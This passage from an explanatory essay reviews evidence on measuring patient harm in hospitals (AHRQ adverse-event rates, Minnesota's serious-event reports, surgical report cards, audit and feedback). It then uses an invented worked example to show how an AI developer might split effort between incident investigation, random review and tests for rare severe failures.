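| Medicare stays with at least one adverse event | 2021 to 2023 | 7.1% to 5.2% |

The broad reviews found little change, while the third row shows a large improvement. One likely reason is that the third row covers a fixed list of 21 kinds of event, including falls, infections and drug reactions, many of which hospitals were trying to prevent. AHRQ credits national efforts to reduce such harm with helping to prevent 20,700 deaths between 2014 and 2017. Harm outside the list could have stayed the same or risen. The improvement also varied between groups of patients. Among patients with other conditions, the unadjusted rate stayed at 70 events per 1,000 stays from 2012 to 2019, although it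 fell by about 3% a year after adjustment for differences between patients.

The last row isn't a continuation of the third, because the government replaced its monitoring system in 2020. Much of the fall in the national rate, from 83.1 per 1,000 in 2021 to 59.4 in 2023, may reflect hospitals returning to normal after the pandemic. AONL's *COVID-19 surges linked to greater risks for all hospitalized patients* describes a study that used the new system and found 59 adverse events per 1,000 admissions in weeks with few COVID-19 patients and 97 in weeks with many.

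Minnesota has relied more on investigating salient failures. Its hospitals must report certain serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, and they share what they learn. According to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Reported adverse health events see slight increase in 2024* (2025), yearly reports rose by more than 66% from pre-pandemic levels by 2023 and reached 624 in 2024. Better reporting could account for some of the rise. But the Star Tribune described 25 wrong-site operations in one year despite rules for marking the correct site. Hospitals already knew how to prevent this error but hadn't made sure that staff did so. In some cases, clinicians had marked the site from memory without the required checks.

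Even when harm falls after measurement begins, the measurement may not be the cause. The American College of Surgeons runs a programme that tells hospitals how their surgical results compare with others'. Researchers compared 263 participating hospitals with 526 similar ones outside the programme. Results improved in both groups, and participation brought no significant extra benefit. The lead author, Nicholas Osborne, says in The University Record's *Issuing hospital 'report cards' had no impact on surgical outcomes* that "reporting data back to hospitals is not enough". Without the comparison group, the improvement in participating hospitals could have been mistaken for an effect of the programme.

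Results from randomised trials are more encouraging for individual clinicians. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review of 292 trials, found that measuring clinicians' work and showing them the results raised the share of cases in which they followed recommended practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points, though the median gain was only 2.7. Feedback worked better when it compared clinicians with top performers and came with a plan for improvement. Most of the trials also included training or reminders, and the review measured what clinicians did, not whether fewer patients were harmed.

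AI developers can correct a model once, which is easier than persuading thousands of doctors to change their habits. But they can't learn much about what to fix from an overall error rate. They also need examples of the errors, an understanding of their causes, and someone with the authority to delay a release.

### Dividing the effort

Srivastava and Sah show that a budget split between two ways of reducing harm prevents the most harm when the last dollar spent on each prevents the same amount. This assumes that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. A team can apply the same principle to incident investigation, random review and tests for rare severe failures by giving each a minimum number of hours and then spending each further hour where the team expects it to prevent the most harm.

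The minimum differs for each activity:

- **Incident investigation:** Investigate the first serious case of each new kind until the cause is clear, then search the logs for other cases with that cause. Later copies mostly need counting.
- **Random review:** Read enough cases to estimate the errors that matter at the required precision. Don't cut this sample when a scandal makes investigators busy.
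- **Tests for rare severe failures:** List the failures that would do more harm in one occurrence than subtle errors do in a year, and try to provoke them under safe conditions. Trout and colleagues recommend something similar for insurers, modelled on the tests in which companies hire people to attack their computer systems.

Suppose a company has 500 hours a month to spend on AI failures and estimates how much harm each successive block of 100 hours would prevent. The figures are invented and, as before, measure harm in hours of people's time.

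| | First 100 hours | Second 100 | Third 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation | 3,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Random review | 2,000 | 1,500 | 900 |
| Tests for rare severe failures | 2,500 | 1,200 | 700 |

The company prevents the most harm, 10,200 hours, by assigning one of its five blocks to investigation, two to random review and two to tests. If it assigned three blocks to investigation after a famous failure and one to each of the others, it would prevent 8,900 hours.

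The figures for tests are the least reliable, because they depend on the probability of events that may never have happened. If they were ten times too high, the five best blocks would include no tests. The company can't know which figures are right, but wrongly leaving out tests would do more harm than wrongly including them. Using one block for tests instead of a third block of random review prevents 650 fewer hours of harm if the lower figures are right, and 1,600 more if the higher ones are.
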